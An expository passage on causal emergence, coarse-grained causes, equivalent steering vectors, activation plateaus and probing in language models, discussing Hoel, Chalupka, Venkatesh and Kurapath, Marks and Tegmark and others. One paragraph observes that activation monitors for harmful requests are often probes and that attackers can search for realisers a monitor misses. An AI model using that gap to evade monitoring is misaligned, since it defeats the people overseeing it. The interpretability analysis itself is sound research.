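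In a system with four states, suppose each of the first three leads to one of those three with equal probability, and the fourth always leads back to itself. If a researcher sets the system to each state a quarter of the time, all four are equally likely to come next, so the entropy of the next state is 2 bits. The uncertainty remaining once the current state is known is 1.585 bits for each of the first three states and zero for the fourth, an average of 1.189 bits. Effective information is the difference, 2 − 1.189 = 0.811 bits.

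Grouping the first three states into one leaves two coarse states, each of which always leads back to itself. If each is set half the time, effective information is 1 bit, which is higher than before the grouping.

But setting the coarse states equally often also changes the experiment, because the fourth fine state is now set half the time instead of a quarter. If the coarse states keep their original probabilities of 3/4 and 1/4, the coarse description carries 0.811 bits, the same as the fine one. The fine description also reaches 1 bit if the fine states are set with the probabilities from the coarse experiment.

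| Probabilities of the four states | Fine description | Coarse description |
|---|---|---|
| 1/4, 1/4, 1/4, 1/4 | 0.811 bits | 0.811 bits |
| 1/6, 1/6, 1/6, 1/2 | 1 bit | 1 bit |

Neither row shows any gain from the coarse description. The gain appears only when a researcher compares the fine figure in the first row with the coarse figure in the second. It can be large, because adding states to the random group pushes the fine figure towards zero while the coarse figure remains 1 bit.

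A coarse description can have more effective information than the fine one even when the system isn't random. Hoel describes six deterministic logic gates in which different states often lead to the same next state. Their effective information is 2.43 bits in the fine description and 3 bits in the best coarse one. The network with eight patterns has a small gain of the same kind. Grouping the five patterns that lead to "are" and the three that lead to "is", and setting the two groups equally often, gives 1 bit instead of 0.954. Setting the groups with probabilities of 5/8 and 3/8 gives 0.954 bits again.

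Hoel defends equal weighting by comparing it to a randomised trial. He argues that a measure of causal structure should depend on what each state leads to, not on how often it occurs. *Causal Emergence 2.0* (Hoel, 2025) adds the example of a logic gate that copies its own value. If the gate starts at 1, it stays at 1 forever, so observation alone would never show what follows a 0. Without knowing that, nobody could say that the first 1 was necessary for the second.

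This is a good reason to set states that rarely or never occur, but it does not determine how often to set each one. A trial that randomly gives a drug to a quarter of its patients is as free from confounding as one that gives it to half. And states can be weighted equally at both levels only if every coarse state contains the same number of fine states.

Hoel also compares a coarse description to a code for sending messages through a noisy channel. The capacity of a channel is the highest mutual information that any choice of input probabilities can achieve. In the system with four states, the capacity is 1 bit, and a researcher can reach it with either description. Grouping the states is a convenient way to find the right probabilities, but it adds no control that the fine description lacked.

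Hoel accepts that the uniform distribution has drawn criticism, and his revised theory no longer relies on effective information alone. One of its scores is determinism plus what he calls specificity, minus 1. Determinism is high when each state has a predictable successor, and specificity is high when different states have different successors. Both range from 0 to 1. When the states at each level are weighted equally, the fine description of the four states scores 0.41 and the coarse one scores 1.

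The coarse description keeps some of this advantage even when its states have probabilities of 3/4 and 1/4, since it then scores 0.81. This happens because the score divides each description's information by the maximum its number of states could carry, which is 2 bits for four states and 1 bit for two. The score measures how efficiently a description uses its states, and a coarse description can be more efficient without giving more control.

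An efficient grouping must also be accurate. According to *Generalized Emergence through Coarse-Graining* (2026), the coarse states in a usable grouping must reproduce the system's behaviour at their own level, and each must be able to replace the fine states it summarises.

### The limits of coarse causes

In *Quantifying Proportionality and the Limits of Higher-Level Causation and Explanation*, Gebharter and Eronen (2023) measure efficiency and control separately. They use Bourrat's normalised variation of information for proportionality, with lower values meaning greater proportionality. They measure a cause's specificity by the share of the effect's uncertainty that setting the cause removes, I(Y; X)/H(Y). They assume that interventions follow the actual frequencies of the states, which rules out the change of probabilities that produces Hoel's result.

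The two measures can rank the same pair of causes in opposite orders. In the network with eight equally likely patterns, the results are:

| Cause | Normalised variation (lower is more proportional) | Share of the output's uncertainty removed |
|---|---|---|
| Grammatical number | 0.61 | 57% |
| Exact pattern | 0.68 | 100% |

Grammatical number is the more proportional cause because it has fewer values that make no difference to the verb. It still gives less control.

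Gebharter and Eronen show that this limit is general. Whether a coarse cause is more proportional than its realisers depends on the case, but it can never be more specific. It affects the output only through whichever realiser is present, so choosing the realiser gives at least as much control. The decomposition gives the same limit because its last term is never negative. A coarse cause is as specific as its realisers when that term is zero, which is how Gebharter and Eronen express Woodward's conditional irrelevance.

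Christian List and Peter Menzies argued that most higher-level causes have the same effect however they are realised. Gebharter and Eronen doubt that such exact equality is common, because a tiny difference between realisers is enough to break it. For example, two brain states that realise the same mental cause might lead to a given mental state with probabilities of 0.70 and 0.69. This is a fair objection to a claim of exact equality. But if the two realisers are equally likely, knowing which one is present adds less than 0.0001 bits of information about the effect. The coarse description may therefore lose very little control even if exact equality almost never holds, so the size of the loss is more informative than whether it is zero.

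Gebharter and Eronen conclude that a coarse explanation can be as good as a fine one but never better, at least when the aim is to show how the effect would have differed if the cause had differed. Woodward defends coarse explanations on similarly modest grounds. When conditional irrelevance holds, they lose nothing, and they are often the only ones anyone can produce. No one can derive share prices from particle physics, even if physics determines them in principle, and Woodward counts something as an explanation only if it sets out what the effect depends on.

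The practical argument is weaker for neural networks, because researchers can calculate the output from any activation pattern. But they lack a short account of which patterns lead to which outputs. A feature can provide one if the patterns that realise it have nearly the same effect.

In *Multiple Realizability from a Causal Perspective*, Ross (2020) makes a stronger case for coarse explanations. She is responding to Elliott Sober's argument that fine detail never makes an explanation worse, although it may be more than people want to hear. Both discuss smoking, which can cause lung cancer through any of several carcinogens. Sober considered a single patient, whose cancer the particular carcinogen explains perfectly well, while Ross considers the disease across a population. Removing one carcinogen would prevent only some cases, because other carcinogens would cause the rest, whereas stopping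 people from smoking would prevent most. She describes smoking as having a broader scope of control, and regards this as an objective reason to prefer it as the explanation.

Ross compares the coarse cause with one realiser at a time, while Gebharter and Eronen compare it with the whole range of realisers. Their conclusions are therefore compatible. A complete list of carcinogens and their effects would explain at least as many cases as smoking does, but any single entry would explain far fewer. Similarly, suppose one of the plural patterns in the eight-pattern network is for "the men". A variable that records only whether the network holds that exact pattern carries 0.09 bits about the verb, compared with 0.55 for grammatical number.

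Researchers who study one component at a time can easily find a cause that applies in only some cases. For example, the Pythia unit that responds most to words such as "women" and "children" is a cause of plural verbs, but it probably contributes little when the subject is "balloons" or "lamps".

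## How many activation patterns come to realise one feature

In the eight-pattern network, only four patterns realise "plural", so a researcher could test them all. A layer of Pythia-70m holds 512 numbers at each token, so nobody could list or test every pattern that realises "plural". The number of such patterns also depends on what makes two patterns count as the same.

### What makes two patterns the same

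The easiest answer is to treat two patterns as the same if they come from inputs that a person would label the same way, such as "the men" and "the women", which are both plural. But a pattern may not contain the information that the person used to label the input. In the prompts "The man I saw yesterday" and "The men I saw yesterday", the 512-number vector at "yesterday" is identical before the first layer, because the model has only looked up that word. No coarse-graining map could therefore give the two vectors different values, even though the prompts have different labels. The label fits that position only after attention has brought information about the noun there.

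A researcher can instead train a classifier on the patterns and treat two of them as the same when the classifier assigns both the same label. This method does depend on the pattern, but the classifier can pick up information that later layers never use, such as a spare copy of grammatical number, and so separate patterns that have identical effects.

Chalupka, Perona and Eberhardt (2016), in *Multi-Level Cause-Effect Systems*, group states by their effects. They write man(i) for setting a system to state i while leaving everything else alone. Two states i₁ and i₂ belong to the same group if, for every possible outcome j,

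P(j | man(i₁)) = P(j | man(i₂))

They call this grouping the fundamental causal partition. In a language model, two activation patterns would belong to the same group if each word in the vocabulary had the same probability whichever pattern was inserted. A feature whose values match these groups satisfies conditional irrelevance.

Chalupka and colleagues tested the idea in a simulated experiment with 100 neurons. Each image contained a horizontal bar, a vertical bar, both or neither, plus random pixel noise. A horizontal bar made half of the neurons fire in a joint pulse with probability 0.8, and a vertical bar made the same half fire in a 30 Hz rhythm with probability 0.8. The other neurons fired in an unrelated rhythm half the time, regardless of the image. An algorithm estimated how the neurons would respond to each of 10,000 images, then grouped images with similar responses. It recovered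 the four kinds of image despite the noise. Grouping the neural recordings by appearance would have split each kind of response in two, according to whether the unrelated rhythm was present.

Sorting states by what usually follows them can also give the wrong groups, because a hidden factor may influence both the state and the outcome. For example, the noun influences both the verb and an unused copy of grammatical number. Chalupka and colleagues prove that, except in special cases, this kind of error may split a true group but never mixes states from different ones. An experimenter can therefore sort states by observation, which takes little effort, and then intervene on a few states from each group to find out which groups to merge.

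The causal groups depend on which outputs the experimenter records. In the eight-pattern network, the pattern for "you" is singular but leads to "are". Suppose the network also chooses correctly between "-self" and "-selves" pronouns, so that the singular "you" leads to "yourself".

| Basis for grouping | Groups among the eight patterns |
|---|---|
| Human label | 4 plural, 4 singular |
| Effect on "is" or "are" | 5 and 3 |
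| Effect on "-self" or "-selves" | 4 and 4 |
| Effect on both choices | 4, 3 and 1 |

The human label matches the effect on the pronoun but not on the verb. Recording more outputs can split a group of patterns but cannot merge two groups. If the experimenter recorded the probability of every token in Pythia's vocabulary, almost every pattern would probably form its own group, because two patterns would rarely produce exactly the same probabilities.

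In practice researchers have to allow small differences, which blurs the boundaries between groups. If they accept differences of up to 0.01 in the probability of "are", pattern A may match B and B may match C, while A and C differ by 0.02. The number of realisers therefore depends partly on how much variation a researcher will tolerate.

The definition also averages over the rest of the prompt. Suppose one pattern produces "are" only in questions and another only in statements. If questions and statements are equally common, the two patterns have the same average effect and belong to the same group, even though swapping them would change the verb in every prompt. An experimenter who wants the patterns in a group to be interchangeable in any given prompt has to compare their effects within each prompt.

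### The null space

Many patterns can have the same effect because later layers do not respond to every change in a pattern. Let f(h) be the scores from which a model calculates its word probabilities, known as logits, when a layer holds the pattern h. For a small change in the direction v, with strength α,

f(h + αv) ≈ f(h) + αJv

J is the Jacobian, a table with one row for each word and one column for each entry in h. Each number in it is the rate at which one word's score changes as one entry changes. The null space of J contains every vector n for which Jn = 0. Adding such a vector to v gives

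J(v + n) = Jv + Jn = Jv + 0 = Jv

So v + n has the same effect as v, as far as this approximation holds. Adding any multiple of n would also work, so infinitely many vectors have the same effect. *On the Non-Identifiability of Steering Vectors in Large Language Models* (Venkatesh and Kurapath, 2026) uses this argument to show that the output alone is not enough to identify one vector as the true direction of a trait such as politeness.

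Vectors with the same effect can be very different, even when they have only three components. Suppose the score for "are" minus the score for "is" equals h₁ + h₂, while h₃ has no effect. Adding either (1, 0, 0) or (0, 1, 0) to the activations raises the difference by 1, although the two vectors are at right angles. Adding (3, −2, 5) also raises it by 1, because the first two components partly cancel and the third has no effect.

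The size of the null space depends on the output. If the output is the difference between two scores, J has a single row, and unless that row is all zeros, the null space has 511 of Pythia's 512 dimensions. If the output is the whole vocabulary, the null space could contain only the zero vector. Venkatesh and Kurapath give typical figures of 50,000 words and 4,000 dimensions, so J has more than enough rows for that to happen. They still expect a large null space, citing evidence that a network's outputs are sensitive to only a small number of directions. That evidence makes it likely that many directions have little effect, but a direction is in the null space only if it has no effect.

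J also differs from prompt to prompt. A direction that makes no difference after "The man I saw yesterday" may matter after another prompt, so there could be far fewer directions that make no difference after any prompt. The proof therefore shows what follows if a shared null space exists, but the size of that space in a real model has to be measured.

Venkatesh and Kurapath add an argument that does not need a null space. A layer's coordinates are partly arbitrary, and rotating them would rotate the steering vector too, without changing its effect. As they acknowledge, the weights would have to change to match. The argument therefore shows that a vector has meaning only relative to a particular set of weights, but it does not provide a second vector with the same effect in a model whose weights are fixed.

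### Plateaus

An output can also stay nearly the same because the pattern has not moved far enough. Janiak, Karwowski and colleagues (2024), in *Characterizing stable regions in the residual stream of LLMs*, studied this in models from the OLMo and Qwen2 families with 0.5 to 7 billion parameters. They ran two prompts and recorded the patterns A and B that the model held at the last token after its first layer. They then went back to the first prompt and replaced A with a mixture,

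A + α(B − A)

using 50 evenly spaced values of α from 0 to 1. For each mixture, they measured how far the final layer's vector moved from its original value.

One pair of prompts was "The house at the end of the street was very", for which the smallest Qwen2 model's top prediction was "quiet", and "The house at the end of the street was in", for which it was "a". As α increased, the output hardly changed at first, then changed sharply, then hardly changed again. Janiak and colleagues call the flat parts stable regions, and others call them activation plateaus. Neighbouring patterns on a plateau have nearly the same effect on the output.

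The median curve over 1,000 pairs of unrelated ten-token prompts from English books had a similar shape. The jump was sharper in larger models and became sharper during training. Models with random weights gave almost straight lines, so the plateaus come from training. Janiak and colleagues report similar results for GPT, Pythia, Phi and Llama models, but not for Gemma. When they made the change after the seventh layer of a Qwen2 model instead of the first, the curves were smoother but still had a clear jump.

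A network's internal activity can vary a lot within a plateau. The perceptrons in these models contain gates, units that scale other signals up or down. In the smallest Qwen2 model, hundreds or thousands of gates in the last layer changed sign between the start and end of the path, but the output jumped only once. Earlier research divided the space of activation patterns into regions called polytopes, with a boundary wherever a gate switches. By that standard, a network's computation would change many times along a path where its output hardly changes. Janiak and colleagues acknowledge that the comparison is indirect, since they did not measure the size of the plateaus or count them.

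Pairs of similar prompts, such as those ending in "a cloud of mist" and "a cloud of dust", gave nearly straight lines. Janiak and colleagues take this to mean that both patterns lie in one stable region. But they divided each curve by its own final value, so a straight line shows that the output changed steadily but not how much it changed. The contrast between similar and dissimilar pairs was also weaker in larger Qwen2 models. The evidence for a boundary between dissimilar prompts is therefore better than the evidence that similar prompts share a stable region.

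Plateaus also make the null-space calculation less reliable. Moving from A towards B has almost no effect at first, so the Jacobian near A would suggest that the direction B − A barely matters. Yet adding all of B − A replaces the first prompt's pattern with the second's. To find out whether a direction is harmless, researchers have to test it at the strength they intend to use.

A plateau also may not correspond to a feature. Janiak and colleagues measured the whole output, so a model might have one plateau for subjects likely to precede "run" and another for subjects likely to precede "float", even if all the subjects are plural. The activation patterns that realise grammatical number would then lie on many plateaus, though they did not test this.

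### Separate directions and split units

Two directions can also produce the same behaviour through different components. Suppose an attention head in a later layer responds to one direction and a perceptron unit responds to another, and each raises the score for "are". A push along either direction would make the verb plural, but the two pushes could affect the rest of the output differently, since the head might also influence the choice of pronoun.

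The coarse-graining map must then count a pattern as plural if it lies far enough along either direction. A researcher who has found one direction may think it is the only one, because pushing activations along it makes the verb plural every time. They might discover the second only when they remove the first and the verb stays plural, which is one reason backup pathways make ablation hard to interpret.

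Sparse autoencoders can divide a feature further, as with Pythia's separate plural units for people and objects. The way researchers train autoencoders may partly explain this. Suppose the pattern for "women" is roughly the sum of a plural vector p and a person vector q. An autoencoder with one unit for p and another for q uses two of the k entries it can keep. A single unit for p + q uses one, which leaves room for other details. When an autoencoder has thousands of units, training can therefore reduce its error by giving each common combination its own unit.

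The number of plural units therefore depends partly on the autoencoder. One with more units, or a smaller k, might divide "plural" differently in the same network. A researcher can recombine the units by counting a pattern as plural when any of them is active, but the units are still not interchangeable, because some affect the verb much more than others.

### An experiment on equivalent steering vectors

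Venkatesh and Kurapath also ran experiments to look for equivalent vectors in Qwen2.5-3B and Llama-3.1-8B. They tested five traits, including truthfulness and agreeableness. For each trait, they built a steering vector v from the difference between the model's average patterns for contrasting prompts, such as requests for a formal and a casual message. They then added a random vector of length 1, at right angles to v, and compared the text the model produced with and without it.

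Venkatesh and Kurapath measured the difference with Cohen's d, which is the gap between two average scores divided by the standard deviation of the scores. By convention, a value below 0.2 is negligible. The mean d was 0.119 in one model and 0.131 in the other. If the scores follow a bell curve, a d of 0.131 means that a text from the higher-scoring group scores higher than one from the other group 54 per cent of the time, compared with 50 per cent by chance. They conclude that many different vectors steer the model equally well.

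This result is much weaker evidence than it appears, because its strength depends on the length of v, which the researchers do not report. Adding a perpendicular vector of length 1 turns v by 45 degrees if v also has length 1, but by less than 6 degrees if v has length 10, in which case we would expect the same behaviour. In an earlier version of the paper, the researchers chose the addition so that the total length stayed about the same. By Pythagoras's theorem, that is possible only if the addition is short compared with v.

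Even a long random addition might reveal little, because random vectors in high-dimensional spaces are nearly perpendicular to almost everything. Llama-3.1-8B has 4,096 dimensions at this point, so a random vector typically extends only 1/64 of its length along any given direction. Even if politeness had exactly one true direction in the model, a random addition would barely change how far the pattern lay along it. The value of d would be small in either case, so the experiment cannot distinguish a trait with one direction from a trait with many.

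The comparison also needs a baseline, because two vectors that both do nothing have the same effect. Venkatesh and Kurapath state that their vectors reliably shift the model's behaviour in the intended direction, but they show the scores for unsteered text only in a plot, so there is no exact figure to compare with 0.119. The earlier version, which covered three traits, is more concerning because random perpendicular vectors used without v were 95 to 100 per cent as effective as v. A random vector is as likely to point one way as the opposite way, so the effects of small pushes along random vectors should cancel out on average. If these vectors appear to do as well as v, the most likely explanation is that v also had little effect on the scores.

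When Venkatesh and Kurapath used a random vector perpendicular to v and of the same length, it moved the logits between 54 and 105 per cent as far as steering did, so the random vectors were not in the null space. The output changed a great deal in ways that did not show up in the trait scores. Many activation patterns may therefore produce the same politeness score but quite different text, so whether they count as equivalent again depends on which output is recorded.

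Venkatesh and Kurapath estimated a null space from the directions in which activations rarely vary across prompts. The Jacobian's null space consists of the directions to which later layers do not respond. These may differ, because activations can stay nearly constant along a direction in all ordinary text while later layers would still respond strongly if a researcher changed the activations along it. Venkatesh and Kurapath acknowledge that they have not verified that the two spaces coincide. They also report that 57 important directions out of 4,096 leave 94.3 per cent of the space, when the figure should be 98.6 per cent.

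A further experiment compared vectors from two extraction methods, which is a better test because neither vector is a slightly altered copy of the other. The cosine between the two vectors ranged from −0.54 to +0.32, where 1 means the same direction, 0 a right angle and −1 the opposite direction. Their effects differed by at most d = 0.27. Under the linear approximation, two vectors of equal length with a cosine of −0.54 could have exactly the same effect on the output only if at least 77 per cent of each vector's squared length lay in the null space. That would be a striking result, provided that each vector clearly outperformed no steering.

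The equivalence was also less complete when Venkatesh and Kurapath compared v with the altered vector across the original kind of prompt, new topics and new genres. For truthfulness and agreeableness, d reached about 0.7 on the original kind of prompt, so a text from the higher-scoring group would score above one from the other group about 69 per cent of the time. They attribute this to greater variance in the classifier's scores. But d is the gap between the averages divided by the standard deviation, so more variance makes d smaller for a given gap. Noisy scores can produce a large d by chance in a small sample, and only a repeat of the experiment could show whether that happened here.

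### Whether many realisers defeat causal analysis

Some critics of mechanistic interpretability argue that if a network can produce one behaviour from many internal states, tracing causes through those states cannot explain the behaviour. Any cause a researcher finds is only one of many, and the network might use another next time. Venkatesh and Kurapath similarly argue that any method that tests claims about internal representations only by changing the state and watching the output will fail to distinguish between equivalent states.

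The reply is that a coarse feature can be the right cause because its realisers vary. Yablo's pigeon pecks at any shade of red, so red, not scarlet, explains why it pecks. Chalupka and colleagues make this reply exact with their causal partition, the coarsest description that keeps all the information about what interventions would do. Merging two of its groups loses some of that information, and splitting a group adds none.

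The partition also makes clear what it means to intervene on a feature. Chalupka and colleagues define setting a coarse cause to a value as setting the system to any state that has that value. The choice of state doesn't matter, because states in the same group have the same effect. When a researcher groups states by human label instead, the choice can change the result, as it did with the two kinds of medium cholesterol.

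The reply works for claims about features but not for claims about what carries them. Venkatesh and Kurapath's proof would undermine the claim that one particular vector is the politeness direction, but not the claim that politeness controls the tone of a response. They suggest that further assumptions, such as that the true vector has few nonzero entries, could narrow down which vector carries the feature, but they have not tested this. Assuming few nonzero entries would not help in the example with three numbers, because (1, 0, 0) and (0, 1, 0) each have one.

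The critics' argument is stronger when the goal is to prevent a behaviour. A researcher needs only one working realiser to make a verb plural, but to guarantee that a model never acts on a harmful request, they would have to account for every realiser of "harmful", including those that no test sentence has produced. If a monitor recognises only some of them, attackers can search for the others.

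## Probing: what can be read from the state and what the network uses

In probing, researchers train a small classifier, called a probe, to detect a feature from a network's activations. Monitors that check a model's activations for harmful requests are often probes. Probing is the easiest of the four tests to run because it changes nothing inside the network. A successful probe shows that the activations contain information about the feature, but not that the network uses it.

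### Training a probe for grammatical number

A researcher who wants to probe Pythia-70m for grammatical number goes through four steps:

1. Collect patterns. Run a few thousand phrases such as "The men in the park" and save the 512 numbers at the last token after a chosen layer.
2. Label them. Mark each pattern 1 if the subject is plural and 0 if it is singular.
3. Fit the probe. A linear probe has a weight for each of the 512 entries and one constant. It calculates a score, s = w·h + b, and turns it into a probability of "plural", 1/(1 + e⁻ˢ). Training adjusts w and b so that the correct labels get high probabilities.
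4. Test it on phrases with new nouns. With familiar nouns, the probe could succeed just by storing the label for "balloons".

Every pattern with a score above zero counts as plural, and the probe's weights define a direction in the activations.

Harding (2023), in *Operationalising Representation in Natural Language Processing*, uses a result that converts a probe's score into an amount of information. The probe's loss is the average of −log₂ p, where p is the probability it gives to the correct label. On new inputs, the expected loss cannot be lower than H(F|h), the uncertainty about the feature that remains once the pattern is known. Therefore

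I(F; h) ≥ H(F) − loss

If singular and plural subjects are equally common, H(F) is 1 bit, and a loss of 0.1 bits means the patterns carry at least 0.9 bits about grammatical number. A high loss is harder to interpret, because the information may be there in a form that a linear probe cannot read.

An unused copy of grammatical number can carry all of this information, and a probe may even prefer it to the part that the network uses. Suppose a layer holds only two numbers, h₁ and h₂, and the next layer uses h₁ alone as the score for "are" minus the score for "is". Four inputs are equally common:

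| Subject | h₁ | h₂ | Verb |
|---|---|---|---|
| the men | 3 | 1 | are |
| the balloons | 1 | 1 | are |
| the lamp | −1 | −1 | is |
| the man | −3 | −1 | is |

A researcher fits a probe by least squares, with a target of 1 for plural and −1 for singular. The only weights that fit perfectly are 0 for h₁ and 1 for h₂. In ordinary runs, h₂ carries 1 bit of information about the verb, but setting h₂ to 1 or −1 at random never changes the verb, so its causal specificity is 0 bits. The probe gives h₁ no weight, even though h₁ controls the verb, because h₁ also varies from noun to noun and so predicts number slightly less precisely.

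### Directions that read well and directions that control

A simple alternative to a trained probe is the mean difference, which is the average plural pattern minus the average singular one. In the example it is (2, 1) − (−2, −1) = (4, 2), so adding it to a pattern does change the verb score. Sadeghi and Becker (2026), in *Do Probing and Steering Favor the Same Directions*, tested a range of directions that runs from a probe to the mean difference:

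w ∝ (Σ + λI)⁻¹ Δμ

Here Δμ is the mean difference, Σ describes how much the patterns vary within each class, and I is the identity matrix. A small λ favours entries that vary little within a class, and a very large λ gives the mean difference. In the two-number example, the direction is (4/(1 + λ), 2/λ), scaled to length 1. Every direction in the table classifies all four inputs correctly:

| λ | Direction | Change in verb score from a push of length 1 |
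|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | (0.02, 1.00) | 0.02 |
| 0.5 | (0.55, 0.83) | 0.55 |
| 10 | (0.88, 0.48) | 0.88 |
| Mean difference | (0.89, 0.45) | 0.89 |

Sadeghi and Becker studied two features in Llama-3.1-8B, Qwen3.5-9B and Gemma-3-12B: whether an answer was true and whether a review was positive. They compared pushes that changed the model's predictions on unrelated text by the same amount, so that no direction could look better just by disturbing the model more. The best probes scored a random positive example above a random negative one 96 to 98 per cent of the time, compared with 60 to 89 per cent for the mean difference.

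For truthfulness, however, the best probe direction shifted the model's preference for true answers only 21 to 64 per cent as much as the mean difference did. For sentiment, it did about as well (99 to 111 per cent). Some directions between the best probe and the mean difference steered sentiment 27 to 56 per cent better than the mean difference, but when probing and steering used matching texts, this gain vanished in two models and shrank in the third. A more consistent result was that, at 59 of 60 combinations of layer, model and feature, the strongest steering directions were at least as close to the mean difference as the best probes were.

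Marks and Tegmark (2023), in *The Geometry of Truth*, had found a larger gap in an older model, Llama 2. They trained probes on true and false statements about which country a city is in, then shifted the model's activations on statements about the meanings of Spanish words. In the table, 0 means no effect, and 1 means that the model labelled false statements true with the same confidence as real truths, or true statements false with the same confidence as real falsehoods.

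| Model | Direction | False made true | True made false |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 2 13B | Logistic regression probe | 0.13 | 0.19 |
| Llama 2 13B | Mean difference | 0.77 | 0.90 |
| Llama 2 70B | Logistic regression probe | 0.55 | 0.99 |
| Llama 2 70B | Mean difference | 0.58 | 0.89 |

The probes classified the Spanish statements about equally well, so accuracy did not reveal the gap in the smaller model. The larger model had almost no gap.

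Marks and Tegmark explain the gap by interference between features. Suppose being plural adds (1, 0) to a pattern and being in the past tense adds (1, 1). Weights of (1, −1) read number perfectly, because the past tense adds 1 − 1 = 0 to the score. But (1, −1) is 45 degrees from (1, 0), the direction that carries number. It equals 2 × (1, 0) − (1, 1), so adding it to a pattern makes the pattern more plural and also less past tense. The weights that best cancel out other features are therefore a poor choice for changing one feature alone.

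A probe's direction can also be wrong because of how the researcher fits it. Emneby, Yocum and Allen (2026), in *Pretty Linear Liars*, studied regression probes, which predict a quantity instead of a category. If the activations are split into uncorrelated directions, each direction gets the weight

w = c/(v + λ/n)

where c is its covariance with the feature, v is its variance, n is the number of examples and λ is a penalty on large weights. Ordinary least squares has no penalty. A direction with a variance of 4 and a covariance of 1 then gets a weight of 0.25, while one with a variance of 0.0001 and a covariance of 0.001 gets a weight of 10. The second barely affects the prediction, because the activations hardly move along it, but it dominates the probe's direction. With λ/n = 0.1, the weights become 0.24 and 0.01.

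Emneby and colleagues probed Llama-2-7B for people's years of birth. They copied the value along the probe's direction from one person's run into another's and measured how far the predicted decade was from the first person's. The mean squared error was 13.7 for the unpenalised probe, the same as with no intervention. It was 7.1 for the best penalised probe and 6.4 for a direction trained on the interventions themselves. The penalised probe also relied partly on interventions, because the researchers used intervention results to choose the penalty.

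The unpenalised probe also predicted badly for new names, so an ordinary test would have exposed it. Such a test would not have worked in a small transformer trained on sequences from a three-state random process, where the unpenalised probe had about a tenth of the penalised probe's error on new sequences but still had almost no effect on the output. This case may be somewhat artificial, because the unpenalised probe, when fitted to every possible sequence, had over 90 per cent of its squared weight along a direction with a variance of about 10⁻¹⁸, which could be rounding error.

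Probe directions often have causal effects. *Don't Ask* (2026) reports that the effect of steering along them grew with steering strength in 30 of 32 combinations of model and concept. The mean difference is not always the better choice. *The Trilemma of Truth in Large Language Models* (2025) reports that it had the weakest causal effect of several truth probes across 48 combinations of model and dataset.

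Higher probe accuracy does not reliably indicate a stronger causal effect. *A Capitulation Direction Emerges With Scale and Is Causally Load-Bearing* (2026) examines directions that predict when a model will give in and change its answer. Removing directions with probe scores of 0.632 and 0.710 had no effect, although the 0.632 score was statistically significant. Removing a direction that scored 0.778 lowered the rate of changed answers by 4.8 percentage points. The three directions came from different models, so the scores may not explain the difference. In *Geometry of Confabulation and Refusal in Small Language Models* (2026), two probes for refusal were equally accurate, but the one fitted before a normalisation step had half the causal effect of the other.

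Probe accuracy is also an unreliable guide to which layer to change. In the speech recognition models tested in *A Probe Shift Is Not a Fairness Fix* (2026), the correlation between a layer's probe accuracy and the benefit of steering there was 0.004 for speaker gender in one model and 0.64 for speaker age in another.

Whether a model will answer correctly may be especially hard to control, because a probe could predict it from the difficulty of the question, and changing the probe's reading would not supply a missing fact. *Operational Proto-Introspection in Looped Language Models* (2026) describes seven ways of choosing a direction for correctness, none of which consistently changed success on new questions, though the tests were small. By contrast, *The Confidence Manifold* (2026) reports that Qwen2-7B's results differed by 9.1 percentage points between the strongest pushes in opposite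 directions, while random directions had no significant effect. But this kind of difference can arise because one push makes the answers worse, which requires no new knowledge.

### Variance and causal weight

A penalty steers a probe away from directions with little variance, which helps only if those directions don't matter. Lampinen, Chan and Hermann (2024) show in *Learned feature representations are biased by complexity, learning order, position, and more* that a very important feature can account for little variance. They trained small networks on 32 binary inputs to compute two features, with one output for each. The easy feature was the value of a single input, and the hard one was whether the sum of four other inputs was odd. The networks learned to compute both perfectly on new inputs.

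The easy feature nevertheless accounted for far more of the variance in the last hidden layer. When the researchers kept only the two highest-variance principal components, one network still computed the easy feature's output perfectly but did no better than chance on the hard one. Yet pushing activations along either feature's direction could reverse that feature's output for every test input. The other feature's output didn't change unless the push along the hard direction was extremely large. Reversing the hard feature's output took a smaller push than reversing the easy one's. Ranking the features by variance explained would therefore have badly underrated the hard one.

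The gap arose partly because the networks learned the easy feature first, and training them on the hard feature first narrowed it. Rare features also took up less variance than common ones. In transformers trained on English sentences, the identity of a noun took up more variance near the output than whether it was singular or plural, perhaps because identity has more possible values. The bias towards easy features is not universal, as one type of image network favoured shape over colour although it learned colour more easily.

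When an easy feature and a hard feature both predicted a label well, classifiers trained on the networks' activations relied more on the easy one, so a probe for a hard feature may instead read an easier one that usually accompanies it. A strong penalty could make this worse by suppressing the hard feature's direction. Emneby and colleagues' best direction for birth year had thousands of times less variance than the largest component, and they do not claim that the directions a network uses must have high variance.

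Variance can also help to interpret a probe's weights. In *Decodability is Not Causality*, Tiwari, Davis and colleagues (2026) used a truth probe to search for sparse autoencoder units that affect a model's output. The units that aligned best with the probe's weights did not necessarily affect the output. The search found more units that did when it also used the units' activation statistics.

### How powerful a probe may be

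A probe may be accurate because it computes the feature itself. Lampinen and colleagues could read their easy feature from an untrained network with at least 98 per cent accuracy. A linear probe can also memorise its training labels. With 512 weights and a constant, it can fit any labels for 513 patterns, unless the patterns all lie in one hyperplane.

Hewitt and Liang (2019), in *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks*, proposed measuring a probe's selectivity, which is its accuracy on the real task minus its accuracy on a control task. They probed ELMo, a 2018 language model, for parts of speech such as noun and verb. For the control task, they gave each word in the vocabulary a random part of speech, which stayed the same wherever the word appeared. These labels have no pattern, so a probe can learn them only by recognising each word and memorising its label.

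| Probe | Real task | Control task | Selectivity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linear | 97.2% | 71.2% | 26.0 |
| One hidden layer of 1,000 units | 97.3% | 92.8% | 4.5 |
| One hidden layer of 10 units | 97.2% | 80.6% | 16.6 |

The large probe gained 0.1 points on the real task and 21.6 on the random one, so its high accuracy is weaker evidence about ELMo. Selectivity can also change which layer looks better. A linear probe was more accurate on ELMo's first layer than on its second (97.2 versus 96.6 per cent) but more selective on the second (31.4 versus 26.0). Hewitt and Liang suggest that the first layer makes individual words easier to identify, which helps a probe memorise.

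*Information-Theoretic Probing for Linguistic Structure* (2020) criticises control tasks for rewarding pure memorisation and for not resembling the linguistic tasks they are supposed to match. In English, "love" can be a noun or a verb, but in the control task it always has the same label. The underlying disagreement is about what a probe is for. To measure how much information a pattern contains, the most accurate probe is best, because its loss gives the tightest bound. But a strong enough probe could work out grammatical number from any layer that preserves the words of the sentence, so a researcher needs a limited probe to find where the network has made the feature easy to read.

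*Information-Theoretic Probing with Minimum Description Length* (2020) offers a compromise by counting the bits needed to communicate the labels to someone who has the activations, including the bits needed to learn or describe the probe. A complicated probe increases this total, so researchers do not have to tune the probe's size to make it selective.

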